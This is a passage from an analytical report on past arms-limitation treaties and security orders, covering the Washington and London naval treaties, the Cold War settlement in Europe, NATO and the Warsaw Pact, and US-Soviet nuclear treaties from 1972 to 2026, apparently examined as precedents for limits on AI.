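The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down and completed a replacement ship, and to report the ship's dimensions and displacement.

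### When the treaty ended

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, when the signatories deposited their ratifications. It had no fixed term. Any of the five powers could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, but it could not end before 31 December 1936. After a termination, the five had to meet within a year.

Accounts give different dates for Japan's notice ending the Washington Treaty, partly because the press had expected it for weeks. Japan's Privy Council passed its resolution on 19 December 1934, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation treaty signed in Washington* (1934). The next day, the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) predicted formal notice around 27 December. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934), dated 28 December, treated notice as already given, while a press telegram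 in Papers Past's *Japan to Act* gave the date as 31 December.

Japan notified the United States on 29 December 1934 that it was terminating the Washington Naval Treaty. Secretary of State Cordell Hull announced that day that the American government had received the notice (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*). He confirmed in a later telegram that the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Saito, had delivered it to him in person (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*). Saito wrote in the note, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), that the treaty would "cease to be in force after the 31st December, 1936".

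Japan thus left on the earliest date the treaty allowed, having given notice two days before the deadline. The treaty had lasted 14 years and 11 months from signature, or 13 years and 4 months from the day it took effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys the treaty as a precedent for limits on AI training, mistakenly puts the notice at the end of a "24-year period".

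### Cruisers, submarines and small carriers

The negotiators at Washington also wanted to limit smaller warships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute over them grew so heated that the powers dropped any limit on their number or total tonnage. They agreed only to limit each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, a ceiling they took from Britain's *Hawkins* class of cruisers.

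Navies soon treated this ceiling as the standard size, since a smaller cruiser risked meeting a stronger one. *Treaty Cruiser* recounts that a race in heavy cruisers began in 1922, when Japan announced a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the other four powers soon followed. The publisher's summary of *Warships After London*, a naval history from Pen & Sword, says that France and Japan made particular use of the unlimited classes to compensate for their inferiority in capital ships. This is unsurprising, since the states with the lowest battleship ceilings had the most to gain from competing in other classes.

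The definition of a carrier left another gap. It covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the total. Japan laid down one, the *Ryujo*, in 1929. Italy cheated outright by understating the weight of some of its ships. Rivals could not easily prove it, because the treaty measured displacement without fuel and no foreign inspector could weigh the ships.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers. The powers tried again at London in 1930, and the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives totals for the classes that Washington had left open:

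| Class | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The London treaty also brought small carriers under the Washington total and extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936. The United States gave up three more capital ships, Britain five and Japan one, which left them with 15, 15 and 9.

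France and Italy, two of the original five powers, did not accept the new totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the other three added an escape clause. If building by an outside power threatened one of them, it could exceed its own total after telling the other two, who could then increase theirs in proportion. This episode shows how hard it is to extend limits as competition moves from one class of weapon to the next, because each extension needed a new agreement.

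Neither treaty limited aircraft, so engineers kept improving carrier planes during the years when the treaties barred most new battleship construction.

### Building after 1936

Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, but few people were alarmed. American and British leaders were sure they could win a naval race against Japan, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals.

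The United States, Britain and France then signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, which set no ratios. It restricted the size and guns of individual ships and required governments to give four months' warning before laying a keel. Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any Washington signatory had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March 1937, according to a list of documents in Cultural Japan's *Court Exh. No. 58*, and on 12 February 1938 it declined to reveal its building plans. By then it had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

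This last treaty was to remain in force until the end of 1942, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, but it let any party at war suspend its obligations. Britain and France were at war by September 1939.

The building that followed was enormous. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier. During the war it built ten battleships and about 140 carriers, most of them escort carriers. (Some tonnage figures show the US fleet growing nearly sixfold from 1940 to 1945, but they mix warships with auxiliaries and contain obvious errors.)

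The timing of this building and the types of ship involved are evidence against the view that the treaties merely delayed it. Delayed building should have surged soon after 1936, and most of all in battleships, which the treaties had held back most. But Congress authorised the biggest expansion in July 1940, a month after France fell to Germany. By StrategyPage's figures, the United States completed only ten battleships in the Second World War, though it had been due to complete 18 capital ships in peacetime, between 1920 and 1926.

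The United States was still below its treaty limits in December 1934, so those limits cannot have been what kept its fleet small. That month the US ambassador in Tokyo, Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, was still urging his government to "rapidly build up our navy to treaty strength". He thought Japan had planned its own navy on the assumption that the United States never would. The war explains most of the surge, and a war between the United States and Japan would have set off a great deal of shipbuilding with or without the treaties.

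A narrower argument, that the treaty's limits pushed designers towards the ships that mattered later, holds up better. *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), a discussion of John Kuehn's book about the board that oversaw American fleet design, partly credits the treaty's constraints for several advances, including the submarines that did so well against Japan. Pearlman (2010), reviewing *Agents of Innovation*, was persuaded that the freeze on battleships had left the US Navy stronger by 1941. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the treaty, since aircraft were improving fast for other reasons.

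### Why Japan left

In 1922 the limits suited Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own. Japan could not expect to outbuild the United States for long, so a guaranteed 60 per cent of the American limit was a reasonable bargain.

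By 1930 naval limitation had become politically dangerous in Japan. Time reported that Japan's chief delegate went to London seeking 70 per cent. He got nearly that across the newly limited classes. Even in heavy cruisers, where the table above gives Japan 60 per cent, the Americans agreed to delay their last three ships, which kept Japan at about 72 per cent until 1936. The treaty still caused an uproar in Japan. That November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year.

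In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without the government's authority. Young naval officers murdered another prime minister in May 1932. Grew concluded that the armed forces were "perfectly capable of over-riding the restraining control of the Government", and cited Manchuria as proof. He also passed on rumours of new plots, which he admitted he could not confirm.

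Japan officially objected to the ratio system. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told the Americans that his government wanted to abolish it and had asked the other powers to end the treaty jointly. None of them agreed. Hull replied publicly that nations had a right to equal security but did not all need equal fleets, because their defence needs differed.

Either side could defend its position, but Japan's statements make it doubtful that the fleet ratios were the main problem. In September 1934, Neville reported in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese foreign minister had said Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's. The minister may have been trying to reassure the Americans, but if he meant it, Japan was giving up the treaty for a right to parity that it did not plan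 to use. When the decision to leave became known, naval commanders celebrated, and officers radioed the news to squadrons and bases.

Japan had not grown strong enough to demand better terms either. Grew calculated that the army and navy were taking about 47 per cent of the national budget, and that the national debt would soon nearly equal a year's national income. He could not see how Japan could afford parity, and predicted that it would compromise once the Americans built up to their limits. He was right about the finances but wrong that Japan would compromise, probably because he assumed that people who considered the cost would make the decision.

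The fixed ratio gave Japanese nationalists a simple grievance, and the exit clause let one power end the treaty for everyone. The lack of inspection probably mattered less than these two faults. The treaty's replacement rules let a navy lay down a new capital ship three years before the old one reached the replacement age of twenty, which suggests that the negotiators expected building to take about three years. A rival could hardly miss a battleship in a dockyard for that long. Some cruisers were heavier than their owners admitted, but Japan left openly, and not because it had caught anyone cheating. In terms of the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier in this report, violations could still be noticed quickly, but Japan had come to mind an open race less.

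The treaty survived several changes of government in Washington and London, but this was a weak test of its rules because those governments did not much want to build more ships. Japan's change of direction was a stronger test, and Japan left the treaty. The balance of naval power had not shifted enough to explain Japan's exit, which counts against the simplest realist account. The exit fits better with Miller's argument that cooperation depends on what kind of governments the great powers have.

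The rules deserve some credit for the years in between. Japan had signed the Nine-Power Treaty on China on the same day as the naval treaty. A U.S. State Department telegram sent around the time Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty pointed out that Japan had a legal right to leave, and that its illegal act had been to violate the Nine-Power Treaty. The army broke the Nine-Power Treaty in 1931, but the navy kept to the battleship halt for another five years. Battleships were easy to count, and Japan's leaders knew that the Americans could answer any new ones with more of their own.

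### How long the effects lasted

A limit on something slow to build still has an effect after it expires. The United States and Japan each laid down their first post-treaty battleships in late 1937, and neither had one in service until 1941. The halt in battleship construction therefore shaped both fleets for about four years after it ended.

The negotiators knew that technology would overtake their definitions, so the Washington treaty provided for a conference eight years after it took effect to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The London treaty, signed before that conference was due, brought small carriers under the rules, but the powers still measured naval strength by tonnage and gun calibre, which did not reflect what a carrier's aircraft could do. Regular revision could have corrected this, but it could not have kept Japan in the treaties once the officers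 who wanted to leave had more influence than the ministers who had signed them.

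## The Cold War order in Europe and its two alliances

The states that kept the peace in Europe after 1945 put much less in writing than the naval powers, which had specified their limits to the ton. The victors of the Second World War never signed a general peace treaty with Germany. They occupied it in four zones, and in 1949 the American, British and French zones became West Germany and the Soviet zone became East Germany. In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states founded NATO by signing the North Atlantic Treaty. The Soviet Union and seven East European governments signed the Warsaw Pact in May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO.

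Each alliance gave its members written obligations, but for about 25 years very few written agreements governed relations between the two. Peace depended on neither side using force to cross the dividing line through Germany.

### The settlement of 1963

For a long time neither side fully accepted that line. West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied, lay deep inside East Germany. The Soviet Union blockaded it in 1948–49, and from 1958 it demanded that the Western troops leave.

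Trachtenberg (1999), in *A Constructed Peace*, traces the danger of these years to the German question, especially whether West Germany would have nuclear weapons. In his account, a fairly stable peace took shape only once the powers had settled that question. By 1963 they had a working arrangement under which Germany would stay divided, Western troops would stay in West Berlin, and West Germany would have no nuclear weapons of its own.

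No single document contained these terms. Governments wrote parts of them down later, in a four-power agreement on Berlin in 1971, a treaty between the two German states in 1972, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states declared Europe's borders inviolable. These agreements came eight to twelve years after the restraint began, so they cannot have caused it, though they may have helped preserve it.

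The order lasted 44 years from the end of the Second World War to the opening of the Berlin Wall in 1989, or 46 years to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. If counted from 1963, it lasted 26 or 28 years. A review in The New York Review of Books gives 43 years for the Cold War itself, from the failure of talks with the Soviet Union in 1947 to German unification in 1990. The longer figures fit a definition of order as the absence of war, while the shorter ones fit a stricter definition that also requires the main states to accept the arrangement.

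Germany's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons outlived the rest of the settlement. Germany renewed the promise when it reunited in 1990 and has kept it since.

### Two dominant powers

No two great powers fought each other in Europe during these decades. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace". In a 1986 article quoted by International Policy Digest, he wrote that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of great-power stability. In a passage quoted in a student essay on E-International Relations, he also asked whether calling years so full of limited wars and revolutions a "peace" stretched the word. Outside Europe, American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, which was a war between great powers if China counted as one in 1950. Statisticians also dispute whether a gap this long between great wars needs a special explanation.

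The political scientist Kenneth Waltz offered an explanation based on the number of great powers. When there are several, each depends on allies, may have to follow a reckless ally into war, and can misjudge who will fight on which side. The governments of 1914 faced all of these problems. When there are only two, each knows who its main opponent is and gains strength mostly through its own efforts, so it can withstand the loss of an ally. China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 and France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, but neither event brought the superpowers close to war.

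The theory fits the outcome but does not explain the timing. There were two dominant powers in 1948, 1961 and 1975, yet the dangerous crises over Berlin and Cuba all came before 1963. Because the number of dominant powers stayed the same, it cannot explain why the crises stopped.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about three decades of American dominance passed without a war between great powers. If peace had depended on the two-power structure, Europe should have become more dangerous, other states should have begun to balance against the United States, and miscalculation should have become more common as new great powers emerged. The structure may still have helped keep the peace during the Cold War, but peace could continue without it.

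Waltz cited deterrence as well as structure. In 1983 he and Robert Art wrote that war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact was practically impossible because of each side's military preparations and the fear of general nuclear war. The structure and deterrence overlapped for almost the whole Cold War, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### Nuclear weapons or the memory of the last war

The case for nuclear weapons is that once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, the losing side in a war could still destroy the winning side. In earlier wars, a state could hope to protect its own cities by defeating its enemy's army.

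Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that this prospect was horrifying but argues that other causes would have been enough to keep the peace. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people without a nuclear exchange. Both superpowers had come out of it dominant in their own regions, and neither had a grievance worth another such war. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Leaders on both sides also believed that a small war between them could easily become a large one.

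The usual reply is that without the American bomb, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in the late 1940s. Mueller doubts that Soviet leaders wanted Western Europe enough to take the risk, or that their army could have conquered it quickly. Even if it had, he argues, the United States could have mobilised behind two oceans and worn the Soviet Union down, as it had Germany and Japan. Stalin knew what American industry could produce, because during the war the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier.

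He applies the same reasoning to Korea. The United States' large lead in atomic weapons did not deter the communist attack of 1950. The Soviet Union learned from the war that even a limited attack on a place of minor importance could bring in a large American army, and it did not sponsor another attack of that kind.

A small calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Suppose a leader thinks a quick conquest is worth 10, a long conventional war would cost 100 and a nuclear war would cost 1,000. If q is the chance that the quick war turns into the worse one, attacking pays only when

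10 × (1 − q) > q × cost of the worse war

With conventional weapons alone, the leader attacks if q, the estimated chance of escalation, is below about 9 per cent. With nuclear weapons, q has to be below about 1 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore change the decision only for a leader whose estimate falls between these two figures. A leader who puts the chance at 30 per cent does not attack in either case, and Mueller thinks all postwar leaders were of this kind. Both thresholds are lower still for a state content with what it has, because it expects less from conquest.

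But such gamblers have existed. By Mueller's own account, those who started both world wars believed they could avoid a long war of attrition. He concedes that nuclear weapons would probably help against a lucky, aggressive risk-taker like Hitler, but regards this as insurance against an unlikely disaster. That concession is substantial for anyone designing an order to last many decades, because such a leader is likely to appear over a long enough period.

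Mueller's best evidence comes from outside the superpower rivalry. With a few exceptions, such as the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Falklands War of 1982, the 48 wealthiest countries had not fought one another since 1945. France and Germany had spent generations fighting or preparing to fight each other, but by the 1980s neither showed any interest in another war. Mueller compares them to Holland, which gave up the great-power struggle in 1713, long before nuclear weapons existed. He concludes that war among developed countries was dying out, much as duelling had.

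He also points out that relations improved while the military balance grew more delicate. By the 1980s accurate missiles with several warheads had increased the advantage of striking first, yet the superpowers had not had a serious confrontation for 25 years. Trachtenberg's date for the settlement fits this record, since the last of the great crises ended in 1962. But the timing also fits a nuclear explanation, because the Soviet Union built a force that could survive an American attack in the same period.

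For the period after 1991, the nuclear explanation predicts that the nuclear powers will continue to avoid war with each other, regardless of how many there are or who governs them. It makes no such prediction for states that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has them. Mueller's theory predicts a wider peace among developed countries, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. He repeated the claim in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (2020), which dismissed fears that an assertive Russia would upset the order as exaggerated.

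Seventeen months later Russia invaded Ukraine. The war was by far the largest in Europe since 1945, though smaller than the Second World War, the kind of war Mueller had called obsolescent. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine but kept their own troops out of the fighting, and Russia did not invade the countries that supplied the weapons. Russia thus attacked a state that had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no nuclear-armed alliance, but avoided war with NATO. That favours the nuclear explanation, although fear of a general war, with or without nuclear weapons, would also explain why Russia and NATO were cautious with each other.

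### Tacit rules and satellites

Gaddis accepted that nuclear weapons and the two-power structure mattered, but he added that the superpowers had learned to compete safely. Opinion Archives' review of his essays, *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, reports his claim that they gradually developed five "rules" for their rivalry. Each superpower respected the other's sphere of influence, avoided direct fighting with the other's troops, and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. Both preferred a familiar oddity, such as a Western garrison inside East Germany, to a tidier but unpredictable arrangement. Neither tried to bring down the other's leaders.

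Nobody negotiated these rules. An essay in Foreign Affairs quotes Gaddis as saying that states had "lucked into" a system that nobody had designed.

The evidence for the first rule is fairly good. The United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956 or invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the Soviet Union only protested when American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Yet both governments denied having any such understanding. The United States could not admit to it without contradicting its principle that all states are equal in law, and the Soviet Union claimed to be acting for socialism.

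Rules that both sides deny are hard to tell apart from ordinary caution. Sending an army into Hungary would have been dangerous for the United States whether or not a rule forbade it. Jervis had the same doubt about the limits observed in the Korean War. The Cuban missile crisis is slightly better evidence for a rule. The Soviet government hid missiles where it had never put them before, then removed them within weeks of their discovery. This suggests it knew it was doing something unusual, though the danger of war was reason enough to retreat.

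The effect of satellites is easier to assess. The United States began photographing Soviet territory from orbit in 1960, and the Soviet Union soon did the same to the United States. Gaddis thought this made a surprise attack harder and gave each government a more realistic idea of what the other had. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a rival with satellites notices cheating after fewer years. Satellites also made possible the nuclear arms treaties that the superpowers signed from 1972.

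If satellites helped keep the Cold War stable, some of that stability should have outlasted it, because the satellites did. The rules were less likely to survive, since a sphere of influence needs two states that agree where it ends, and after 1991 Russia and the West did not agree about Ukraine. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann thought the rules had helped keep the peace but considered them ethically flawed and ultimately unstable. Surveillance did not prevent the invasion of 2022. American intelligence watched Russian troops gather for months and published much of what it saw, which deprived Russia of the advantage of surprise, but Russia attacked anyway. Governments could learn from satellites what a rival was about to do, as they could from the meetings of the Concert, but this did not change the rival's aims.

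### Why the order ended in 1989

The Cold War order might have ended much earlier if it had depended only on the distribution of power. American Diplomacy's *The New Cold War History* (1998) observes that by the early 1960s capitalism had revived, the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, and the West was well ahead in nuclear weapons. It suggests that nuclear weapons stabilised the Cold War but probably also prolonged it. The fear that prevented a war would also have discouraged either side from pressing a weakening rival too hard. If so, the order lasted more than 25 years after the balance of power shifted.

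The Soviet economy continued to fall behind, but the Soviet army was still the largest in Europe when the order broke up. The government had changed its view of what the army was for. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent it into Budapest and Prague, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, declared in 1988 that other countries were free to choose their own political systems. When Poles voted against their communist government in June 1989 and East Germans opened the Berlin Wall that November, several hundred thousand Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

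The realist explanation that Gorbachev gave up Eastern Europe because the Soviet Union could no longer afford it is reasonable but incomplete. Economic weakness explains why he wanted change, but not why he accepted so much of it so quickly. Earlier Soviet leaders had governed a poorer country and held on to Eastern Europe at greater cost.

### One rivalry, two alliances

NATO and the Warsaw Pact opposed each other across the same border for 36 years. Each had one superpower and several much weaker members.

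| | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | April 1949 | May 1955 |
| Founding members | 12 | 8 |
| When a member could leave | After 20 years, on one year's notice | At the end of the 20-year term, on one year's notice |
| Members in early 1991 | 16 | 6 |
| Years in being | 77 so far | 36 |

The Warsaw Pact's members renewed it for another 20 years in April 1985. They dissolved it on 1 July 1991, with 14 years of that term left and nearly six months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Under its terms, the treaty would also have ended if Europe had adopted a general treaty on collective security. Europe never did, and the Pact ended because the governments that had signed it were gone.

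Those governments had mostly owed their power to the Soviet army. Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the Pact, and Soviet troops overthrew its government within days. The Pact's largest joint operation was its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of its own members. Albania, which did not border any other Pact state, left that year and went unpunished. Once the Soviet Union stopped using force, the new governments in Warsaw, Prague and Budapest asked Soviet troops to leave and had little reason to remain Soviet allies.

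NATO had also been through changes of government in its member states. The clearest test was Spain, which joined in May 1982 under a conservative government. The Socialists, who had opposed membership, won the election that October. After more than three years in office, they held a referendum on membership, campaigned to stay in, and won. France left NATO's military command in 1966 but remained a party to the treaty, and it rejoined the command in 2009. A member could loosen its ties to the alliance and both would survive.

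Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, offers a more general explanation of why some security institutions survive a shift in power. Great powers will not obey rules that no longer suit them, and the more great powers an institution has, the more they quarrel over rewriting its rules. The most durable institution should therefore have a single great power and rules that mainly restrict the other members. The Concert of Europe was fragile in this respect because it had five great powers and rules for all of them. NATO has only one, the United States, and its weaker allies, except Britain and France, give up nuclear weapons of their own in return for protection.

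The Warsaw Pact is a problem for this theory, because it too had one great power and rules that mainly restricted the other members. Choi could answer that minor members obey only while the great power can enforce the rules, and that the Soviet Union was failing by 1991. But the Soviet Union stopped enforcing them in 1989, when it still had the troops to do so. A dominant member can keep an alliance together only while it is willing to use force or the other members want to belong.

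The comparison is imperfect because the two alliances faced very different circumstances in 1991. The United States had won the Cold War and was stronger than ever, and several former Warsaw Pact members were asking to join NATO. NATO might therefore have survived even with much worse institutions.

### The forecast that NATO would fade

Realists expected NATO to dissolve as the Warsaw Pact had, only more slowly. Waltz wrote in 1993 that "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are." A year later Mearsheimer called the alliance an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet threat. In a passage Choi quotes, he wrote that with that threat gone, NATO must "either disappear or reconstitute itself on the basis of the new distribution of ...".

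NATO survived the end of the Cold War and expanded, admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and reaching 32 members when Sweden joined in 2024. Waltz later explained that the United States had preserved it as a way to influence European foreign policy. Mearsheimer's second possibility also allows for NATO's expansion while American power was at its height. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that is consistent with an alliance either ending or growing is little help in predicting how long one will last.

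The political scientist Celeste Wallander gave an institutional explanation in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000). She argued that an institution's survival depends on what its rules and procedures, which she called its assets, can be used for. Some assets serve one purpose, such as plans for repelling a particular invader, while others are general, such as procedures for consulting, planning together and running a multinational command. An alliance whose assets are all specific to an external threat will disappear when the threat does. Wallander found the common explanation, that states keep old institutions because new ones are hard to build, incomplete because it would apply equally to institutions that fail.

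NATO had assets of both kinds. Its second purpose had always been to keep its members from fearing one another, especially West Germany. Members trained together, shared defence plans and placed forces under joint command, so each could see what the others were doing. After 1991 they used the same headquarters and procedures to organise a peacekeeping force of about 60,000 in Bosnia. The Warsaw Pact had much less to reuse. Its wartime command ran through the Soviet General Staff, which the new East European governments wanted to escape.

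This explanation is the most useful one for designers, because they can examine an institution's procedures before the threat disappears. However, Wallander studied only NATO, after it had already survived, and it is easy to call an asset general once someone has found a second use for it. Her theory also did not have to account for a very long period without a threat, because Poland and the Baltic states wanted protection from Russia throughout the 1990s, and the older members shared their concern after 2022.

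### Binding the strongest member

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won such a war could dominate weaker states or abandon them, but often does better to join institutions that restrict how it uses its power. It gives up some immediate advantage, and in return weaker states accept an order that will still favour it after its power has declined. The weaker states gain some protection against being dominated or abandoned.

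The bargain works only if the strong state's promise is credible. Ikenberry thought democracies could make more credible promises because foreign governments can see how they make decisions and can lobby the people who make them. He therefore expected the Western order to outlast the Cold War, and it did. Cohrs (2025), in *How to Renew World Order*, adds that the architects of the Atlantic order created shared norms and practices as well as institutions, and credits these with much of the reason the order lasted so long.

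But the years after 1991 were an easy test of Ikenberry's claim. His theory is about a leading state that keeps its commitments as it grows weaker, or when breaking them is tempting. For at least a decade the United States grew relatively stronger, and governments of both parties wanted NATO to continue. Their support fits equally well with binding institutions and with an American interest in leading Europe.

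Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 was a harder test for NATO. That month, shortly before taking office, he refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a founding member of the alliance. In February his defence secretary told the allies that the United States could no longer focus primarily on European security. In June, under American pressure, the members agreed to raise spending on defence and related purposes to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight NATO members for opposing an American purchase of Greenland, but he dropped them within days, after talks with the alliance's secretary general.

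Cohrs wrote in July 2025 that the democracies had lost their American leader, at least for the time being, and that the postwar order was in danger of disintegrating. This describes the political relationship between the United States and its allies better than it describes their treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty has no end date, and in December 2023 the US Congress barred any president from leaving it without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. That law makes formal withdrawal harder, and it is the kind of domestic restraint one would expect from Ikenberry's argument.

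The North Atlantic Treaty cannot make an unwilling American president fight, because it requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when an ally is attacked. A president can also withdraw troops or publicly doubt the promise of defence without breaking the treaty, and each such doubt makes the promise a weaker deterrent. The spending agreement suggests that the Europeans understand this, since they have stayed in the alliance but have also begun spending money to prepare for the possibility that the United States will not defend them.

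Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and the European members together have a much larger economy than Russia. The Europeans could probably sustain some alliance without the United States, though replacing American satellites, transport aircraft and commanders would take years. NATO's written rules have protected its membership fairly well, but its main promise, to defend any member that is attacked, still depends on what the American government would do in a crisis, and voters can change that government every four years.

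## US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on nuclear arms, 1972 to 2026

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on written limits to their nuclear arms. Each could now count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, so each could check whether the other was keeping to the agreed numbers. Most of the treaties covered strategic weapons, meaning heavy bombers and long-range missiles, on land or in submarines, that can reach the other side's homeland. The table lists seven agreements and how long each was legally in force.

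| Treaty | What it limited | In force from | Planned term | Ended | How it ended | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for strategic missiles | 3 Oct 1972 | 5 years | 3 Oct 1977 | Expiry | 5.0 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against strategic missiles | 3 Oct 1972 | Unlimited | 13 June 2002 | US withdrawal | 29.7 |
| SALT II | Strategic missiles and bombers | Never | To end of 1985 | Nov 1986 | US stopped observing it | 0 |
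| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1 June 1988 | Unlimited | 2 Aug 2019 | US withdrawal | 31.2 |
| START I | Strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | 5 Dec 1994 | 15 years | 5 Dec 2009 | Expiry | 15.0 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | Deployed strategic warheads | 1 June 2003 | To end of 2012 | 5 Feb 2011 | Replacement by New START | 7.7 |
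| New START | Strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | 5 Feb 2011 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 5 Feb 2026 | Expiry | 15.0 |

The median is 15 years. It is still 15 if one leaves out SALT II or counts the seven years during which both sides roughly kept to it.

That median depends heavily on the time limits negotiators set, which were 15 years for START I and at most 15 for New START. Neither side ever withdrew from a treaty with an end date. The two open-ended treaties lasted about twice as long as the median, and the United States withdrew from both. Two treaties are too few to show that leaving out the end date makes an agreement last longer, especially since they covered different weapons from the rest.

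### Whether the limits were unbroken

When New START expired, commentators often described the limits as continuous since SALT I. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* states that strategic weapons had no treaty-bound cap "for the first time since 1972", and *After New START* (2026) also says they were last uncapped in the early 1970s.

No treaty in force limited either side's strategic missiles and bombers for 17 years and two months, from the expiry of SALT I in October 1977 until START I took effect in December 1994. Another gap opened in December 2009, when START I expired 14 months before New START took effect. SORT was in force at the time, but it only required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to end. New START replaced SORT before then.

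A treaty with working limits on strategic offensive weapons was in force for 35 of the 53 years and four months from October 1972 to February 2026. Even that count is generous, because New START gave both sides until 2018 to meet its ceilings. However, at least one bilateral nuclear treaty was in force on every day of the period, with the ABM and INF treaties covering most of the gaps.

### Keeping limits without a treaty in force

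SALT I froze missile launchers at roughly the number each side had or was building. It did not limit warheads, so both sides kept fitting several to each missile, much as the naval powers had turned to cruisers after capping battleships. Shortly before the agreement lapsed in 1977, each government said it would stay within the limits while the two negotiated a successor, provided the other did the same.

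Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed that successor, SALT II, in June 1979. It would have capped each side at 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its vote on the treaty, so the vote never took place, although the Federation of American Scientists says the Senate refused to ratify it. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's terms anyway.

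Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II as "fatally flawed", but as president he stayed within its limits for more than five years. In 1985 he took a working missile submarine out of service so that a new one would not breach them. The limits did well on the test of a change in government, since Reagan wanted something different from Carter and still complied. Legal obligation cannot explain his compliance. A likelier reason is that the Soviet Union could have expanded its arsenal faster than the United States, because it had missiles large enough to carry more warheads than SALT II allowed and factories already producing more.

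Observance was loose, however. The Soviet Union had 2,504 missiles and bombers when it signed, and it never scrapped the 250 or so that a ratified treaty would have obliged it to. American officials also accused it of testing one more new type of missile than the terms permitted. The informal pledges held both sides roughly where they were but did not produce cuts.

Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, and in November it exceeded one of them by adding another bomber armed with cruise missiles. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev tried informal restraint again, this time to reduce their arsenals. They made parallel announcements and withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Nobody inspected these withdrawals, and Russia's remaining short-range weapons were one of the main American complaints about New START in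 2026.

### START I and the end of the Soviet Union

Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under agreed rules. When the Soviet Union dissolved five months later, the treaty was not yet in force, and more than 3,000 of the strategic warheads it was meant to cover were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

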